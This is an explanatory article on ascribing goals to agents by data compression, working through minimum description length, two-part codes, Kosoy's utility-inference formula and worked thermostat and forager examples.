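# Inferring an agent's goal by compressing its behaviour

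## What does it mean to describe behaviour by a goal, and what is a two-part code?

Goal ascription means attributing a goal to a system based on its behaviour. Economists do this when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases, and psychologists do it when they work out what a mouse in a maze is trying to reach. In machine learning, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. A utility function represents a goal formally by assigning a number to each course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers.

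One precise way to infer an agent's goal is to treat the task as data compression. An observer describes the agent's behaviour in two steps, first stating a goal and then picking out the agent's behaviour from all those that serve the goal at least as well as it does. The proposal is that the agent's goal is the one that makes the whole description shortest. This applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978, and it leads to a formula that Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, proposed for inferring utility functions.

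### Every behaviour maximises something

A thermostat that acts only once can illustrate the terms "environment" and "policy". Its room starts out cold or warm with equal probability, and the thermostat either heats or idles. Heating a cold room makes it warm nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it cold. Heating a warm room makes it hot, and idling leaves the temperature unchanged. A list like this of situations, actions and the probabilities of their consequences is called an environment. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could meet. The thermostat has two possible actions in each of two situations, so there are four policies.

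Let the utility function be 1 if the room ends up warm and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected utility is its average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Always idling scores 0.5, always heating scores 0.45, and the backward policy, which heats the room only if it is warm, scores 0. An observer who sees the thermostat follow the first policy has some reason to say that its goal is a warm room.

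Now suppose the thermostat always heats, perhaps because a relay has stuck. It does badly at producing warm rooms, but other utility functions fit it perfectly. One gives 1 whenever the thermostat heats and 0 whenever it idles. Another gives 1 whatever happens. No policy scores higher than "always heat" on either. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and so seems to have that as its goal. It also gives the example of a rock, which can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

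The trick works for any policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the reward R(s, a) for a policy π as 1 if a is the action that π takes in situation s, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward then follows π exactly. This contrived function, which rewards only what the agent does, is the copying goal. Grace (2021), restating an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, applies it to a creature that only twitches on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 for whatever it does.

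Theorems in decision theory, going back to John von Neumann in the 1940s, show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. We can't use these theorems to distinguish goal-directed systems from others if the utility function may depend on the whole history of what the agent did, because expected utility then trivially describes any behaviour, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes.

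More observation does not solve this problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an experimenter who can put an agent into one environment after another and watch it act optimally in each. They give three reasons why the experimenter might still not know the agent's reward. First, two rewards may make the same policy optimal in the environments tried so far, an ambiguity that better-chosen environments remove. Second, two rewards may differ only in scale and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so there is no meaningful difference to discover. Third, a constant reward makes every policy optimal in every environment, so no number of experiments can rule it out. Amin and Singh set this case aside by defining success so that an algorithm must find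 the true reward only when that reward is not constant.

Another response is to admit only utility functions that depend on the outcome, not on the agent's actions along the way. This excludes none of the thermostat's policies. "Always heat" is the best policy for a function that ranks hot above warm above cold, "always idle" is best for the reverse ranking, and the backward policy is best for a function that prefers both extremes to the middle. The restriction matters more in a richer environment. If the thermostat also registers the day of the week, and heats a cold room only on Tuesdays, no function of the final temperature makes that policy better than all the others: heating on Tuesday requires warm to be worth more than cold, and idling on Wednesday requires the opposite. But the restriction still allows the constant function, and the Tuesday policy is optimal for it.

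So every agent maximises some U, and saying only that gives no information about the agent. The constant function is easy to state, but an observer learns nothing about the policy from it, because every policy does equally well by it. The copying goal determines the policy completely, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's form, stating the goal involves stating the policy. What people ordinarily mean by a goal takes less to state than the behaviour does and still excludes most of the alternatives.

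Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and they include Occam's razor among the candidates. Applying it here requires a common unit for the effort of stating a goal and the effort of stating whatever the goal leaves open, which information theory provides.

### Codes, probabilities and programs

A code gives each object in a set its own string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. The object's code length is the number of bits in its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of three objects a, b and c with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. A reader who receives 010 can only split it into 0 and 10, which means a followed by b. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 0 would be the beginning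 of 01, and 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a. A two-part description needs a prefix code for its first part so that the reader can tell where that part stops.

Prefix codes satisfy Kraft's inequality, which says that if the codewords have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, then the sum 2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … is at most 1. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as bits. The probability that the record starts with a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). Since no codeword is the start of another, the record can start with at most one of them, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. For Grünwald's code, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

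Prefix codes and probability distributions correspond to each other, and everything later depends on this correspondence. For any probability distribution over a set of objects, there is a prefix code that gives an object of probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Conversely, any prefix code with codeword lengths L defines probabilities 2^(−L) that sum to at most 1. An object of probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, one of probability 1/4 gets 2 bits, and one of probability 1/1,000 gets about 10. People who work on MDL skip the rounding and allow fractions of a bit, since they care about code lengths and never send actual messages. An object of probability 0 has infinite code length, so banning certain utility functions is a special case of assigning code lengths to them, in which the banned ones get infinite length.

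The correspondence converts a probability distribution over policies into a code length for each policy. The observer compares the agent's policy against a baseline distribution, which determines how many bits it takes to describe the policy without mentioning a goal. If the baseline gives each of the thermostat's four policies probability 1/4, each takes 2 bits. If it gives "always heat" probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, "always heat" takes 1 bit and the others take about 2.6 each. An agent with two actions and 1,000 distinct situations has 2^1,000 policies, and under the uniform baseline each takes 1,000 bits. The observer need not believe that the agent was drawn at random from the baseline because, as Grünwald insists, using a code does not commit anyone to the view that the data came from the corresponding distribution.

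The budget also limits the number of short codewords. In any code, at most two objects can have a 1-bit codeword, at most four a 2-bit codeword, and so on. A given code can therefore shorten fewer than one in a million strings of a given length by more than 20 bits. This is why a large amount of compression is evidence of a pattern, but only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the data. After seeing the data, anyone can devise a code that gives that data set the codeword 1 and gives nothing else a codeword. The copying goal seems to have been chosen in the same way, to fit a policy that had already been seen.

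One especially general code describes each object by a program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the object and then halts. The length of the shortest such program is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). The string 0001 repeated 2,500 times is 10,000 bits long, but a one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is tiny. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly consists of an instruction to print followed by the whole string.

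The definition depends on the language, but a program in one language can run in another if an interpreter precedes it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proved this in the 1960s. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it may matter a good deal for goals, since "keep the room warm" is presumably a short program in any sensible language, and an interpreter could easily be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be as large as one likes, because somebody could design a language in which their favourite account of an agent has the codeword 0 and every rival is enormously long. They note that deciding which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Abel and colleagues would call the language part of the observer's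 frame of reference, and the description-length approach does depend on the observer in this way. An observer can fix a language and a baseline once and apply them to every agent, but some arbitrariness remains in that choice.

No program can take an arbitrary string and return the shortest program that prints it, so anyone who wants to calculate actual lengths has to use a narrower code whose lengths are computable, as Rissanen did.

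### Adding the two lengths

Rissanen's paper of 1978, *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned the link between compression and pattern into a rule for learning from data. Given data D and a collection of hypotheses, choose the hypothesis H for which

L(H) + L(D|H)

is smallest. The first term is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis. The second is the number of bits it takes to state the data to a reader who already has the hypothesis. If H is a probability distribution, the second term is log₂(1/P(D|H)), so a hypothesis that fits well makes it small. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents the rule as a mathematical form of Occam's razor in which the trade-off between the complexity of a theory and its fit is automatic. Both terms are in bits, and nobody has to decide how much fit a given amount of complexity is worth.

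Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a very similar rule ten years earlier, in a 1968 paper on sorting items into classes. Their principle, minimum message length, also adds the length of a model to the length of the data given the model. According to Grünwald, Wallace developed it without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by the time he published, but took his inspiration mainly from Kolmogorov and from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike.

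The two schools calculate in much the same way but disagree about what the first term, L(H), means. For Wallace it comes from a prior probability, L(H) = log₂(1/P(H)), so by Bayes's theorem the hypothesis that gives the shortest message is also the most probable. Rissanen refused to assume that any hypothesis under consideration was true. He regarded a model as a language for describing regularities in the data, and the data as all there is. For goals, this means that Wallace would treat a goal's code length as a judgement of how likely agents are to have that goal. Rissanen would treat it as a convention of description, and a separate argument would be needed to show when the shortest code identifies the agent's actual goal.

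For example, a string of 1,000 bits, 100 of them ones, takes 1,000 bits to send as it is. A shorter description first states the number of ones, which can be anything from 0 to 1,000. A uniform code for these 1,001 possibilities needs log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. The description then identifies the string among all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. The number of such strings is the binomial coefficient "1,000 choose 100", so this part takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, or about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the raw length.

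This code is standard in the field. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) use it to state which of m measured variables matter for predicting some quantity. They first encode the number of variables that matter, k, and then which ones, for a total code length of log(m + 1) plus the logarithm of "m choose k".

The count of ones is one of many models, and the table compares it with three others. The count assumes the ones are spread evenly, with 25 in each quarter of the string.

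| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the string, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: all strings equally likely | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number of ones in the string | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Number of ones in each quarter | 32 | 455 | 487 |
| The string itself | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

(A reader also has to know which of the four kinds of description is coming. A 2-bit label does that for all of them alike and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

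The first row is too crude. It takes no bits to state, but it misses the one pattern in the string. The last row is the extreme of overfitting, which means building the accidents of the data into the model. It fits perfectly but saves nothing, because every bit removed from the second column is added to the first. The third row overfits more mildly. Counting the ones in each quarter separately shortens the second part by about 10 bits but lengthens the first by about 22, so the whole description gets longer.

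Whether a refinement overfits depends on the data. If all 100 ones fell in the first quarter, the model in the third row would give by far the shortest description, at about 270 bits. If the string had 500 ones instead of 100, stating their number would add 10 bits and save only about 5, for a total of roughly 1,005 bits, compared with 1,000 if the count were left out. The rule would therefore select the model without the count. This is the right result, since a fair coin would be expected to give about 500 ones.

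Grünwald makes the same point with curves. A polynomial of high enough degree passes exactly through any set of points but tends to predict new points from the same source badly. A straight line may miss the trend. A two-part code for the points consists of the polynomial's coefficients and how far each point lies from the curve. The total length is usually smallest for a curve of modest degree with small errors.

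The same string can describe an agent's behaviour if each position stands for a situation, with 1 for "heat" and 0 for "idle". It is then the policy of a thermostat that can meet 1,000 situations and heats in 100 of them. Encoding this policy takes 1,000 bits under the uniform baseline. The two-part code is about 526 bits shorter, and this difference is the saving. So far the model is only a count of how often the thermostat heats, which doesn't explain why it heats. Goal ascription replaces the count with a utility function.

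### One part or two

MDL has changed a great deal since 1978, and its modern form makes much less use of two-part codes because of a problem with the first term, L(H). When a hypothesis is a probability distribution, the correspondence between probabilities and code lengths determines L(D|H), but no comparable rule determines L(H). The same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another, and Grünwald warns that this puts the procedure in danger of becoming arbitrary. Rissanen's early papers looked for the code that minimised the worst-case total length, which required the awkward step of dividing continuous parameters into a grid. In 1985, Andrew Barron proposed measuring a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, but this length is hard to compute.

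Two-part codes also waste codewords. Suppose the hypotheses are nine biased coins, with chances of a one of 0.1, 0.2, up to 0.9. To describe the string with 100 ones, a two-part code names a coin, which takes log₂ 9 or about 3.2 bits, and then encodes the string using the code for that coin. With the 0.1 coin the second part takes 469 bits, for a total of about 472. The string has nine descriptions, one for each coin, but a sender needs only the shortest. The other eight still count towards the sum that Kraft's inequality limits to 1.

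A one-part code avoids this by assigning a single codeword to each string for the whole family of coins. One way to build it is to average the nine probabilities that the coins give to a string and use the code for that average. The result is never longer than the two-part code, because a sum is at least as large as its largest term. Another method, due to Yuri Shtarkov, starts with the probability that the best-fitting coin gives to each string. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so each is divided by their sum. This gives the normalised maximum likelihood code, which Rissanen adopted in 1996. It is longer than the best-fitting coin's code by the same amount for every string, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. Both are universal codes, meaning that whatever the data, they do nearly as well as the member of the family that turns out to fit best.

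For the family of all biased coins and strings of 1,000 bits, the excess of Shtarkov's code is about 5.3 bits. Adding this to the 469 bits for the 0.1 coin gives 474.3, almost the same as the 474.4 bits for stating the number of ones and then the string. The totals agree because the count code wastes nothing. A two-part code is wasteful only to the extent that its models overlap, giving the same string more than one description. Every string has exactly one number of ones, so the count code describes it in only one way. It gives each string exactly the same length as the one-part code that averages over all possible biases with equal weight.

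Grünwald and Roos report that thirty years of work have shown no conceptual or mathematical need for two-part codes, and that the known guarantees for two-part estimators also hold for the general kind. They keep a separate first term only when choosing among several models. There they minimise the code length of the model's label plus the code length of the data under that model's universal code, and they recommend an ordinary code with ordinary probabilities for the label. The modern method therefore uses an explicit code for whatever the investigator wants to learn and a one-part code for everything else.

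Goal ascription aims to learn an agent's goal, so it needs a code that specifies a single utility function, as a two-part code does. A one-part code that averaged over all utility functions would describe a thermostat's policy at least as briefly as any two-part code based on the same code lengths, but it would give only a number of bits, without identifying a goal. Goals also overlap far more than counts of ones do, since one policy can serve many goals. For example, heating a cold room serves the goals of a warm room, a high electricity bill and dry walls.

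The extra length of the two-part code shows how clearly the data favour one model. It equals log₂(1/q), where q is the share of the averaged probability that comes from the best single model. For the string with 100 ones, the 0.1 coin contributes nearly all of the averaged probability, so naming it adds almost nothing to the length. For a string with 145 ones, the 0.1 and 0.2 coins fit almost equally well, and naming the better one adds about 0.9 bits compared with averaging. If two utility functions tie for the shortest description of a policy, the extra length is at least one bit, and the code lengths give no reason to choose one function over the other.

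## How does a utility function become part of a code for a policy?

A biased coin gives every string of 0s and 1s a probability, so specifying the bias also fixes a code for the strings. A utility function gives each policy a score. The scores rank the policies, but a ranking does not determine how many bits each policy should take. To use a goal as the first part of a two-part code, an observer has to turn the ranking into code lengths.

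Kolmogorov proposed in 1974 that a statistical model of a string could be a finite set of strings that includes it, with no probabilities involved. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2002), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, describe the two-part code that goes with this proposal. The first part is the shortest program that lists the members of the set S. The second part is the position of the string in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The total is

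K(S) + log₂|S|

plus a constant for the program that puts the two parts together. The reader can work out the length of the second part from S, so nothing has to mark where it ends. The count of ones in a 1,000-bit string was a model of this kind, since it narrowed the string down to the set of all strings with 100 ones.

If we know an agent's goal and how well the agent achieves it, we can also narrow down which policies it might be following. For an agent with policy π and a utility function U, the high-scoring set S(U) contains every policy whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. This set always includes π, so an observer can describe π by stating U and then giving π's position in a list of S(U).

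### The forager

An imaginary forager meets 20 equally likely situations. In each, there is food on exactly one side, and the forager turns left or right. It has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible policies, so under a uniform baseline each takes 20 bits to encode. Its actual policy is to turn towards the food in 18 situations and away from it in the other two.

Suppose the utility function "food" counts the situations in which the forager turns towards food, and takes 5 bits to state. One policy scores 20, another 20 score 19, and 190 score 18, so the high-scoring set has 211 members. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 211, or about 7.7 bits. The whole description therefore takes 12.7 bits, saving 7.3.

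To decode this, the reader must know where the food is in each situation and have a planner, a procedure that works out which policies score well on a given utility function. Both are the same whatever the goal, so they don't affect the comparison between goals.

The set has to include every policy that scores at least as well as the forager's. A set of only the best policies would leave out the forager, which missed twice. A set of only the policies with exactly 18 hits would include it, and with 190 members would shorten the description by 0.15 bits. But 190 policies also have exactly two hits, so a forager that nearly always turned away from food would get an equally short description under the goal of food. When the set also includes the better policies, the set for a forager with two hits contains 1,048,555 of the 1,048,576 policies, so the goal saves almost nothing.

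Suppose a predator is near in exactly the two situations where the forager turns away from the food. Another possible goal is then "food unless a predator is near". Its utility function counts the situations in which the forager turns towards food when no predator is near and away from it when one is. The forager's policy is the only one that scores 20 out of 20. Let this goal take 11 bits, including 6 for the "unless" clause. The constant goal is very simple, so let it take 1 bit. The copying goal takes 22 bits, with 20 to list the turns and 2 to mark the start of the list.

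| Goal | Bits for the goal | Policies that do at least as well | Bits for the policy, given the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20 | 20 |
| Constant | 1 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 21 |
| Food | 5 | 211 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| Food unless a predator is near | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Copying | 22 | 1 | 0 | 22 |

These goal lengths are made up, but a single prefix code can have all of them at once. The 2^20 copying goals, one for each policy, are 22 bits long and together use a quarter of the total that Kraft's inequality allows. The constant goal uses half and the two food goals use a little over 3 per cent, which leaves room for other goals.

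Using the constant goal makes the code 1 bit longer than using no goal, and using the copying goal makes it 2 bits longer. A richer language for goals may express the copying goal in fewer bits.

"Food unless a predator is near" gives the shortest description, at 11 bits. It beats "food" because its extra clause takes 6 bits and removes the need for a 7.7-bit index. If the clause took 8 bits, the description using "food" would be about 0.3 bits shorter, and the observer would treat the two turns away from food as unexplained mistakes. The observer adds a clause to the goal whenever stating it takes fewer bits than listing the exceptions it explains, so the rule needs no separate setting for how many mistakes to tolerate.

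A margin of 1.7 bits is weak evidence, though. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure how typical an item is of a set S by its randomness deficiency, which is log₂|S| minus the length of the shortest description of the item, given the set. A large deficiency means that the item has some regularity that most members of the set lack. The predator clause shows that the forager's policy has a deficiency of about 1.7 bits in the "food" set. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that, among strings with a fixed number of ones, at most a fraction 2^(−m) can have a description more than m bits shorter than log₂|S|. The same counting argument applies here, so for m = 1.7, up to about 30 per cent of the policies in the set could have some rule that explains their misses and saves as many bits as the predator clause does.

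### Baselines that are not uniform

The uniform baseline gives every policy the same description length, which is often unreasonable because "always turn left" is simpler than a policy with 20 unrelated turns. Let ξ be any baseline distribution over policies, where ξ(π) is the probability of a policy π and ξ(S) is the total probability of the policies in a set S. Describing π without referring to a goal takes log₂[1/ξ(π)] bits.

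Once the reader knows that π is in S(U), all the other policies drop out. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, ξ(S(U)), makes them add up to 1 again. The policy π now has probability ξ(π)/ξ(S(U)), so picking it out takes log₂[ξ(S(U))/ξ(π)] bits. Adding the cost of the goal gives the full code length:

K(U) + log₂[ξ(S(U))/ξ(π)]

Under a uniform baseline, the ratio ξ(S(U))/ξ(π) is just the number of policies in S(U), and the formula reduces to the one for the forager. In general, subtracting the full code length from log₂[1/ξ(π)] gives the saving:

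log₂[1/ξ(S(U))] − K(U)

The probability of the agent's own policy has cancelled out, leaving a comparison between how hard it is to do as well as the agent and how hard it is to state the goal. For the forager, 211 of the 1,048,576 policies do at least as well at finding food, or about one in 5,000. That fraction corresponds to 12.3 bits, while stating the goal takes 5 bits.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an observer attributes a goal to an agent. A broken forager might always turn left in a place where the food happens to be on the left in 18 of the 20 situations. Under the uniform baseline, the goal "food" saves 7.3 bits for this forager too. If the baseline instead gives "always left" a probability of 1/8 and spreads the rest evenly over the other policies, the broken forager's policy takes only 3 bits to describe without a goal. Stating the goal alone takes 5 bits, so including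 it makes the description longer. A baseline that favours simple policies thus stops an observer from attributing a goal to a simple mechanism that serves it by luck.

Kosoy makes a choice of this kind in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of her research programme, where the baseline for a closely related formula is a Solomonoff prior over policies. A Solomonoff prior generates objects by running random programs, so a policy that a short program can produce gets a high probability. This gives "always left" a short code without anyone listing such policies by hand. However, the probabilities can't be computed exactly, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity can't.

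### Kosoy's formula

Kosoy's formula for inferring utility functions is part of PreDCA, a proposal for an AI that identifies its user, infers the user's utility function from the user's behaviour and acts on it. (Kosoy has since renamed the proposal twice, and it is now called Computational Superimitation.) *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, by a team in the SERI MATS research programme, takes the formula from a video of Kosoy's. IBP, or infra-Bayesian physicalism, is Kosoy's theory of agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. Without that theory's machinery for locating programs in a physical universe, the formula is

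P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U) + g)

where g is log₂(1/p), and p is the probability that a policy drawn at random from ξ does at least as well as the agent's policy by the standard of U. Kosoy calls g the agent's intelligence relative to U. A goal gets more weight if it is simple and if few policies serve it as well as the agent's does.

The formula does not mention codes for policies, but it ranks goals in the same order as the two-part code. The probability p is the baseline probability of the high-scoring set, ξ(S(U)). The rest is algebra:

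1. The weight of U is 2^(−K(U)) × 2^g, which equals 2^(−K(U)) / ξ(S(U)).
2. Its logarithm is log₂[1/ξ(S(U))] − K(U), which is the saving.
3. The saving equals log₂[1/ξ(π)] minus the code length under U.
4. The term log₂[1/ξ(π)] is the same for every U, because it depends only on the agent's policy and the baseline.

So the goal with the shortest code has the largest saving and the most weight. Each extra bit of code halves a goal's relative weight. The set code comes from Vereshchagin and Vitányi, and the weights come from Kosoy. The algebra that connects them, the forager's figures and the accounting for the agent's score below are worked out here.

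If the four goals in the forager's table were the only candidates, "food unless a predator is near" would have 77 per cent of the total weight, "food" would have 23 per cent, and the constant goal and the copying goal would share about 0.1 per cent. An observer who reported only the goal with the shortest code would hide that "food" is still a serious possibility.

The SERI MATS team paraphrases g in terms of the chance that a random policy is better than the agent's, but the formula also counts policies that are equally good. This is essential, because if only strictly better policies counted, p would be 0 and g would be infinite for any goal that the agent serves perfectly. The constant goal and the copying goal would then get infinite weight for every agent.

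Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a precursor of the quantity g in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He suggested measuring how strongly a process has steered the world by counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one in the process's order of preference. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates this in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the count divided by the number of possible outcomes. The second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

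Kosoy's g applies the same calculation to policies instead of outcomes, which makes it less sensitive to luck. A forager that guesses may find food on a particular day, but g scores its policy, which covers all 20 situations. Yudkowsky's measure requires the observer to know the order of preference in advance, because otherwise the observer could always choose an order that puts the actual outcome first. Kosoy's g also subtracts K(U), which penalises such a choice, so the observer can use g to look for the goal as well as to measure how well the agent serves it.

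Kosoy's 2023 overview gives several candidate measures of how agent-like a policy is, and one of them contains the same difference, log₂(1/p) minus a complexity. That complexity covers the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. Beliefs matter because a forager that wants food may still turn the wrong way if it is wrong about where the food is. The forager's table avoids this problem by assuming that the agent and the observer agree about the environment.

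There is still little evidence for the formula. The SERI MATS team warned that they might have misunderstood parts of Kosoy's work. Kosoy has described the exact formula as a guess made after a short time, though she is more optimistic that something similar is correct. Because the formula agrees with the two-part code, it can be derived from a principle that people have used successfully elsewhere, but the derivation has a gap.

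### The cost of knowing how well the agent did

The forager's description gives the reader a goal and a position in a list of 211 policies. To draw up that list, the reader also needs to know that the forager scored 18, since a score of 17 would have produced a list of 1,351. In Vereshchagin and Vitányi's code, the first part has to specify the set. The high-scoring set depends on both the goal and the agent's score, but K(U) counts only the bits needed to specify the goal.

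The obvious solution is to state the score. "Food" has 21 possible scores, from 0 to 20, so a uniform code takes log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. This raises the total for "food" from 12.7 to 17.1 bits. "Food unless a predator is near" also has 21 possible scores, so its total rises from 11 to 15.4 bits. The order of the two goals stays the same, and both totals are still below the 20 bits for no goal. The constant goal has only one possible score, so its total stays at 21 bits.

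The extra bits matter more for an agent that serves its goal less well. The next table shows how many bits it takes to describe foragers with different numbers of hits under the goal "food".

| Turns towards food | Policies that do at least as well | Goal and policy | Goal, score and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 19 | 21 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 18 | 211 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| 17 | 1,351 | 15.4 | 19.8 |
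| 16 | 6,196 | 17.6 | 22.0 |
| 15 | 21,700 | 19.4 | 23.8 |

With 15 hits, the description takes 23.8 bits including the score. This is more than the 20 bits for the policy alone, so the observer should not ascribe the goal of food to this forager. Without the score, the description would appear to save 0.6 bits. The observer would need at least 17 hits to justify ascribing that goal.

Stating the score works badly when a utility function has many possible scores. If all 1,048,576 policies had different scores, stating the score would take 20 bits, as many as stating the policy directly, so using the goal would save nothing. The observer can avoid this by sending the policy's rank instead. The reader lists all the policies from best to worst, using a fixed rule to break ties, and the rank is the position of the agent's policy in that list. For the forager with 18 hits, the rank is at most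 211.

This time the reader does not know in advance how many bits the rank takes, so the observer needs a prefix code for whole numbers. Vereshchagin and Vitányi use one that gives the number of binary digits first and then the digits themselves. It takes about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits for a number with n digits. Such codes, called universal integer codes, give every whole number a codeword whose length grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number. The rank 211 takes 14 bits in this code, compared with 7.7 for a position in a list of known length. "Food" would then take up to 19 bits in total, and almost all of the saving would be lost.

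A code designed for this list can do better. To see how much better, suppose again that no two policies tie. Under the uniform baseline, the formula without the score gives the policy of rank r a length of log₂ r bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/r. These "probabilities" add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,048,576 ≈ 14.4

The values of 2^(−length) for all the policies add up to 14.4. Kraft's inequality requires a sum of at most 1, so no prefix code has these lengths. Dividing each value by 14.4 solves the problem and adds log₂ 14.4, or about 3.85 bits, to every policy's length.

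This is the same correction that Shtarkov made for biased coins, with the possible scores in place of the coins. Each score defines a set of policies that do at least that well, and the set for the agent's actual score is the smallest one that contains its policy. The resulting code describes the goal explicitly and uses a one-part code for the score. This fits the modern use of MDL, since the observer wants to learn the goal and has no separate interest in the score.

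The repair adds fewer bits when policies tie. For "food", where many policies share each score, the sum is 8.05 instead of 14.4, so the repair adds 3.0 bits. The forager with 18 hits then takes 15.7 bits. The one with 15 hits takes 22.4, which is still too many to justify attributing the goal to it. For the constant goal, the sum is exactly 1, so the repair adds nothing.

The missing bits can affect the choice between goals, because some goals need more of them than others. A utility function with only two possible scores never needs more than 1 bit, while one that gives each of the forager's policies a different score needs 3.9. Kosoy's formula leaves these bits out, so it favours finely graded goals over all-or-nothing ones by up to about 3 or 4 bits in an example of this size. The omission also means that we can't read the formula strictly as Bayes's theorem. The prior probability of the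 goal would be 2^(−K(U)) and the probability of the policy given the goal would be ξ(π)/ξ(S(U)), but the values of ξ(π)/ξ(S(U)) don't add up to 1 across policies.

The correction grows slowly as problems get larger. With 1,000 two-way choices and no ties, the sum is about 694 and the correction is 9.4 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the policy. The correction can change the result when the record of behaviour is short or the goal saves only a few bits overall, but not when the goal saves hundreds of bits.

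The uncorrected saving is also, in one sense, already a sound measure of evidence. If we draw a policy at random from the baseline, the chance that any goal saves at least s bits is at most 2^(−s). For a particular goal U, a saving of at least s bits means that the policy is among the best for U, in a set whose total baseline probability is at most 2^(−s−K(U)). The chance that this happens for at least one goal is no more than the sum of these bounds over all goals. This sum is at most 2^(−s) because the terms 2^(−K(U)) add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

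The forager's best goal saves 9 bits before any correction. The probability that a random policy would do as well under any goal is at most 1 in 512. For the forager with 15 hits, the apparent saving of 0.6 bits puts the same bound at about 66 per cent, which is no evidence of a goal.

This result sets a stricter standard than an ordinary significance test because the term K(U) corrects for the number of goals that the observer could have tried. The term ξ(S(U)) is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as good. A forager that turned at random would have 15 or more hits only 2 per cent of the time, and many scientists would count that as statistically significant. But it means little if the observer was free to choose the goal after watching the forager. A 5-bit goal is one of up to 32 equally short ones, and a random policy may well do this well on one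 of them by luck.

### Codes for the world instead of the policy

A similarly named link between goals and compression answers a different question. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2021) shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world as easy as possible to describe in a particular code. The code describes states of the world, and policies matter only as ways of bringing those states about.

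His example is building a house. Imagine a code that gives short codewords to states of the world with a house and long codewords to states with only a pile of lumber. A builder who turns the lumber into a house reduces the number of bits this code needs to describe the world. In general, an agent that prefers some states to others acts as if it wanted a short description of the world in a code that gives its preferred states the shortest codewords.

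The mathematics uses the correspondence between probabilities and code lengths. Given a utility function u over states x, define a probability distribution

P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length of x is then log₂ Z − αu(x). As the first term is the same for every state, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the lowest expected code length. (Wentworth uses powers of e, which makes no difference.) The construction also works in reverse, because any code for states defines a utility function that is higher for states with shorter codewords.

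The thermostat from earlier prefers a warm room, with utility 1, to a cold or hot one, with utility 0. With α = 1, the probabilities are 1/2 for warm and 1/4 each for cold and hot, so the codewords have 1, 2 and 2 bits. The policy of heating only a cold room leaves the room warm 95 per cent of the time, and describing the result takes 1.05 bits on average. The average is 1.5 bits for always idling, 1.55 for always heating and 2 for the backward policy. Policies with higher expected utility therefore have results that take fewer bits to describe on average.

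The equivalence does not hold directly when utility has no upper limit. For an agent that always wants more paperclips, larger numbers of paperclips would need ever shorter codewords, but no codeword can be shorter than 0 bits. In reply to a reader's question, Wentworth suggested leaving the probabilities unnormalised and comparing code lengths only with one another. One state's codeword can then be 3 bits shorter than another's even if neither has a finite length.

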